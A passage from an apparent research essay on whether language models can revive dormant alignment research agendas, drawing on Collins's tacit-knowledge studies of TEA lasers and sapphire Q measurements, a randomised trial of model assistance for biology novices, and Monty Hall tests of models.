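| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | A gain of about two times, with no sudden change within 18 months |
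| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing | The last to go |

Africa thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck on the third kind. For three of the five, the team says it has not found the right precise questions. A model can suggest 20 ways to formalise a concern, but a person has to judge which one captures it. Africa admits he has hardly any quantitative evidence about this kind of work, so the central claim rests on his experience and conversations with people at AI companies.

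His figures for mathematics are already out of date. He cited a best score of 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Theory may therefore lag less than he expected in the first two kinds of work. The benchmark doesn't measure the third kind, because it gives the model problems that somebody else wrote.

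Yudhister Kumar was more optimistic, arguing in May 2026 that AI will greatly speed up theoretical work. In the case of the stopping proof, a person found the question and a model found the proof, as Africa would have predicted. But finding proofs is also a large part of what theorists do, so the example gives Kumar's view some support too.

Nobody has published the figures needed to work out how much time the model saved. Suppose the project would have taken 12 weeks without AI, and the model made the proof almost instant. If Wyeth needed 2 weeks to formulate the problem, the work went about six times as fast. If formulating it took 10 weeks, the work went only about 1.2 times as fast. Kumar could be right in the first case and Africa in the second. One success is also a poor sample, since researchers rarely write up the theorems that a model failed to prove.

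A dormant agenda has lost the person who formulates its problems. Agent foundations may soon face a mild version of this. According to AIXI Labs, Wyeth is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety work, because he increasingly thinks that superintelligence may come soon. A theorist in that position could leave behind a list of precisely stated open problems, with a sentence on why each one matters. Kosoy's report does something similar, and newcomers could now give a model some of the problems on such a list before they fully understand the agenda. However, the list would run out, and some of its problems would turn out to be badly posed.

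Wyeth's question could also serve as an easy test of whether models can add to such a list. One could give a model the 2018 paper on stopping complexity and a description of Golden Handcuffs, make sure it has had no access to the answer, and ask it what to prove next. It might well propose a coding theorem for stopping machines, since theorists in this area routinely ask whether the classical theorem carries over. The test would be more informative if the model ranked that question among 20 others and Wyeth ranked the same list without seeing the model's order.

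Even a good ranking would not test whether the framework is right. A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement argued that AIXI is the wrong model for the problem because it maximises reward, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want. On this view, progress on alignment requires a theory of agents that try to learn what the signal means. Wyeth holds, provisionally, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence. A newcomer could not use a correct proof about stopping machines to decide between these views.

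## Skills that did not pass through text: laser builders and a laboratory trial

If some research skills pass only between people who work side by side, a language model will not get them from even a carefully kept archive. Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge began with such a case. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he searched the laboratories of the University of Essex for a master's thesis topic in 1970 and ended up writing about a group that was trying to replicate a new type of laser.

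### The TEA laser

The TEA laser ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") sends an electrical pulse through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, the current tends to jump across the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970 that it had solved the problem. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

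Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the design reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The papers were mostly useful for finding out what others had achieved. Laboratories learned to build the laser through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Four of the 12 main links he mapped involved somebody moving for a longer stay.

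Contact helped because the papers left out details that mattered, such as the position of a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Collins and Thorne explain that a builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the laser would not work. The wire to the upper electrode was then too long and so had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current). People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, often without knowing why this helped.

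Contact between laboratories could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. But they saw each other as competitors, and did not get in touch even after he told them who else was working on the laser.

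Some scientists also withheld information by answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. A researcher who has left an alignment agenda has less reason to withhold information, but an interviewer who asks poor questions will get the same result.

Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A model that has only read a research agenda's archive is in much the same position as that somebody, though an agent that reruns the old experiments is better placed to pass on the skills.

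The study does not prove that text could never have been enough. Collins accepts that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser without help. Scientists who can telephone an expert usually do, so it is hard to know how far they would have got otherwise. One later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that used it still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

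### The sapphire measurements

In the 1990s, physicists were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They wanted a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibration dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration after t seconds is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q)

where A₀ is its size at the start. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with a Q of 10⁸ takes about 13 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting vibration. With a Q of 2 × 10⁷, it takes less than three.

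Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting Q values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ for about 20 years. Western groups could not get above about 5 × 10⁷, and some physicists had begun to doubt the Russian figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how the disagreement ended.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Russian left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They kept trying because they had watched him work and still trusted him. He returned in June 1999 with another piece, and after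 a week they measured a Q above 10⁸.

The Glasgow group say they learned patience most of all. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, whereas their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a value. He also saved time on each run by pumping out less air, and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. The thread had to be greased, which he sometimes did by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the group began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

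The Moscow group had already published some of this in a book. They wrote that a film of fat mattered, and they included a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take as a schematic sketch. Like Naur's group B, readers could have the information and still not see that it applied to them.

The visits may not explain the whole improvement, because the 1998 piece of sapphire was poor. However, an American-grown crystal also gave a high value in 1999. That July, an Australian group reported an independent replication using a tungsten wire.

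Collins suggested that experimenters publish how hard a result was to get, a practice that would suit any archive. They might report, for example, that it first took 17 months and about 165 runs but now takes around seven runs. Newcomers who have failed 30 times could then tell whether they are doing something wrong or giving up too soon.

### Whether the knowledge was only unsaid

One could object that all of this knowledge could be put into words, since somebody eventually wrote down "keep the wire short" and "use lard". In *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (2013), the sociologist Michael Lynch notes that secrets and other relational knowledge are tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships, and argues that they show ambiguities in the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge.

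Collins largely accepts the objection for relational knowledge. In his reply to reviewers, he calls the idea of relational knowledge the key to separating the three kinds. Setting it aside leaves only somatic and collective knowledge. In their recent paper, he and Thorne also answer that any particular piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but an active science keeps producing more of it.

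That second answer is weaker for a dormant agenda. If nobody is working on it, its unwritten knowledge has stopped growing, and a patient interviewer could in principle record much of it. The newcomers will add to that knowledge once they run experiments on newer models, but they will learn the new part firsthand.

The laser and sapphire studies are thus better evidence that papers leave knowledge out than that the knowledge can never be put into words. Collins did not think the deepest kind of tacit knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the broad language of their science. People who revive an alignment agenda will often share such a language with its original researchers, if they come from neighbouring agendas.

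Some of the skills lie between a missing fact and a community's judgement. The Glasgow physicists could not put the right amount of grease into words, but they could recognise it by the band it left on the crystal. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, which one person can convey to another by pointing. He thought photographs could not replace direct showing. The next study touches on whether video can.

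### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

The closest thing to a controlled test of whether models can replace an experienced colleague comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using models.

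The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, with no one to teach them. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it.

The trial found no clear difference between the groups, but too few people finished to rule one out. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

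The researchers had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. So the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models enabled a large share of beginners to complete a task that nearly everyone fails without them. It can't rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter a great deal to someone trying to save months.

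Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The estimated probability that the true effect was positive was about 86%. This is suggestive, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished.

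The group with models also made more partial progress, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. A model may thus help people start and advance even if it does not help them finish, a distinction that is also useful when reviving unwritten knowledge.

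The trial is less clear evidence about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, so watching somebody may have replaced part of what a mentor provides. The models also gave wrong information on another task, which a beginner often can't detect. A better model could fix that ordinary error without conveying any tacit knowledge.

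The trial also had no third group with a human teacher, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difficulty a teacher would have removed. A trial of reviving unwritten alignment knowledge should include such a group, for instance newcomers who can ask a former researcher questions for an hour a week.

### Sorting the skills of alignment researchers

Alignment research requires little manual skill, but it involves other skills that papers rarely describe. The table sorts three of them by Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. Nobody has tested this classification on alignment researchers, so both the classification and the suggestions that follow are inferences from the cases above.

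| Skill | Probable kind | What could be recorded | What would still need contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running studies with human judges | Mostly relational | Screen recordings of pilot sessions; each version of the instructions, with the reason for the change | Sensing in conversation that a judge is confused |
| Noticing that a training run looks wrong | Relational, with a trained eye that resembles somatic skill | Run logs and plots, with the expert's verdict before the outcome was known | Practice with quick correction |
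| Knowing which results colleagues will trust | Collective | Reviews, forum threads and recorded meetings, in part | Working with people from the agenda |

In many alignment studies, people judge the output of models, for instance by deciding which of two arguing models is right. Suppose the judges in a pilot keep choosing the longer argument. The researcher watches a few of them and sees them scroll past the quoted evidence, so she moves it to the top of the page. In her paper, she will probably write only that she revised the interface after a pilot. A ten-minute screen recording would show the problem, but without one, a newcomer who builds a new interface could repeat the mistake. Someone would have to get the judges' consent to record them at the time.

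The ability to spot problems in a plot is harder to pass on. An experienced researcher may glance at a plot of a model's error during training and say that the error is falling too fast, perhaps because test questions have leaked into the training data. Her judgement resembles the Glasgow physicists' feel for grease, but a plot can be copied exactly. If she marked 100 old plots as healthy or suspicious, with a sentence on each, newcomers could practise on them and check their answers within seconds. A model that reads images could be tested on the same set. If logs recorded every run, a program could also calculate Collins's measure of difficulty with no extra work, by counting the failures before the first success.

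The sapphire case suggests that learning whom to trust may take less contact than expected. The Glasgow physicists became confident in the Russian results within days of visiting Moscow, though they already had years of training. A group reviving a research agenda might therefore gain more from working alongside a former researcher for a week or two than from the same hours spent on documentation.

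Inheriting a community's sense of whom to trust also has a drawback. Western physicists doubted a correct result partly because they had weak ties to the people who had obtained it. Researchers on an alignment agenda may have ignored good work for similar reasons, and a newcomer who learned their habits perfectly would go on ignoring it.

### Collins on language models and collective knowledge

Collins doubts that a model can learn this kind of judgement from text, for the reasons he and Thorne drew from the physicists who ignored a fringe paper. They add that when a model seems to get cleverer, it is often because people have since written down the answer.

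Collins and Thorne's main test uses the Monty Hall problem. A game show hides a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching then doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still recommended switching when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume this was because people had discussed it online or developers had corrected it.

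In April 2025 they posed a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. All 20 models they asked recommended switching to win the car, while all ten people whose answers they counted considered that the contestant might want the goat.

The striking contrast comes from a slightly uneven comparison. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and left out four, two of them because they gave no explanation. One of those two was a plain "yes", which is also what the models answered. ChatGPT had also coped well with another of Collins's invented puzzles, in which the goats soil the ground on the way to their boxes, and he and Thorne admit that they do not know how it did so. Under their theory, models will solve the apocalypse version once enough people have discussed it, so a later success would not count against them, and each new test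 needs a new puzzle.

Collins, Thorne and two colleagues extend the argument in *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which classifies 13 ways models fail. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the researchers think that models lack the upbringing that teaches people when to admit uncertainty, and so tend to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. This would be a serious fault in a guide to a dormant research agenda, because a newcomer who asks why somebody dropped an experiment may get a plausible but false reason.

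Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, attributes more of a community's knowledge to language models. She describes them as instances of collective human knowledge, which people bring out through dialogue. Her essay is theoretical and draws on long conversations with ChatGPT-4, so it offers a way of thinking about models more than a test of them. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects Collins's argument for collective tacit knowledge and proposes a social account of understanding instead. If that is right, a community's judgement consists of what its members have each learned from dealing with one another, and there is less reason to think that any part of it is impossible in principle for a model to learn.

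In practical terms, this reply is that a community's discussions contain much of its practice. On a forum, a model can read a result and see who challenged it, which answer satisfied them and which posts got no reply. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" criteria like the physicists' from written sources alone. They object that physicists would not want to replace judgements of relevance with statistics, because a new idea always starts out rare. This is a fair warning about a model that only repeats the majority view, but researchers can also ask a model to argue for the unpopular side.

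Former members of an agenda could help settle the question for their own field. They could privately mark 50 old results that they took seriously and 50 that they ignored, all cases where nobody wrote down the reason. A model with the full archive would then try to sort the 100 results into the same two groups, as would newcomers who had spent three months working with a former member. Guessing would get about 50 right, give or take five. Collins's view would have good support if the model scored 60 and the newcomers 85. If both scored 85, the archive must have contained most of what the newcomers learned in person.
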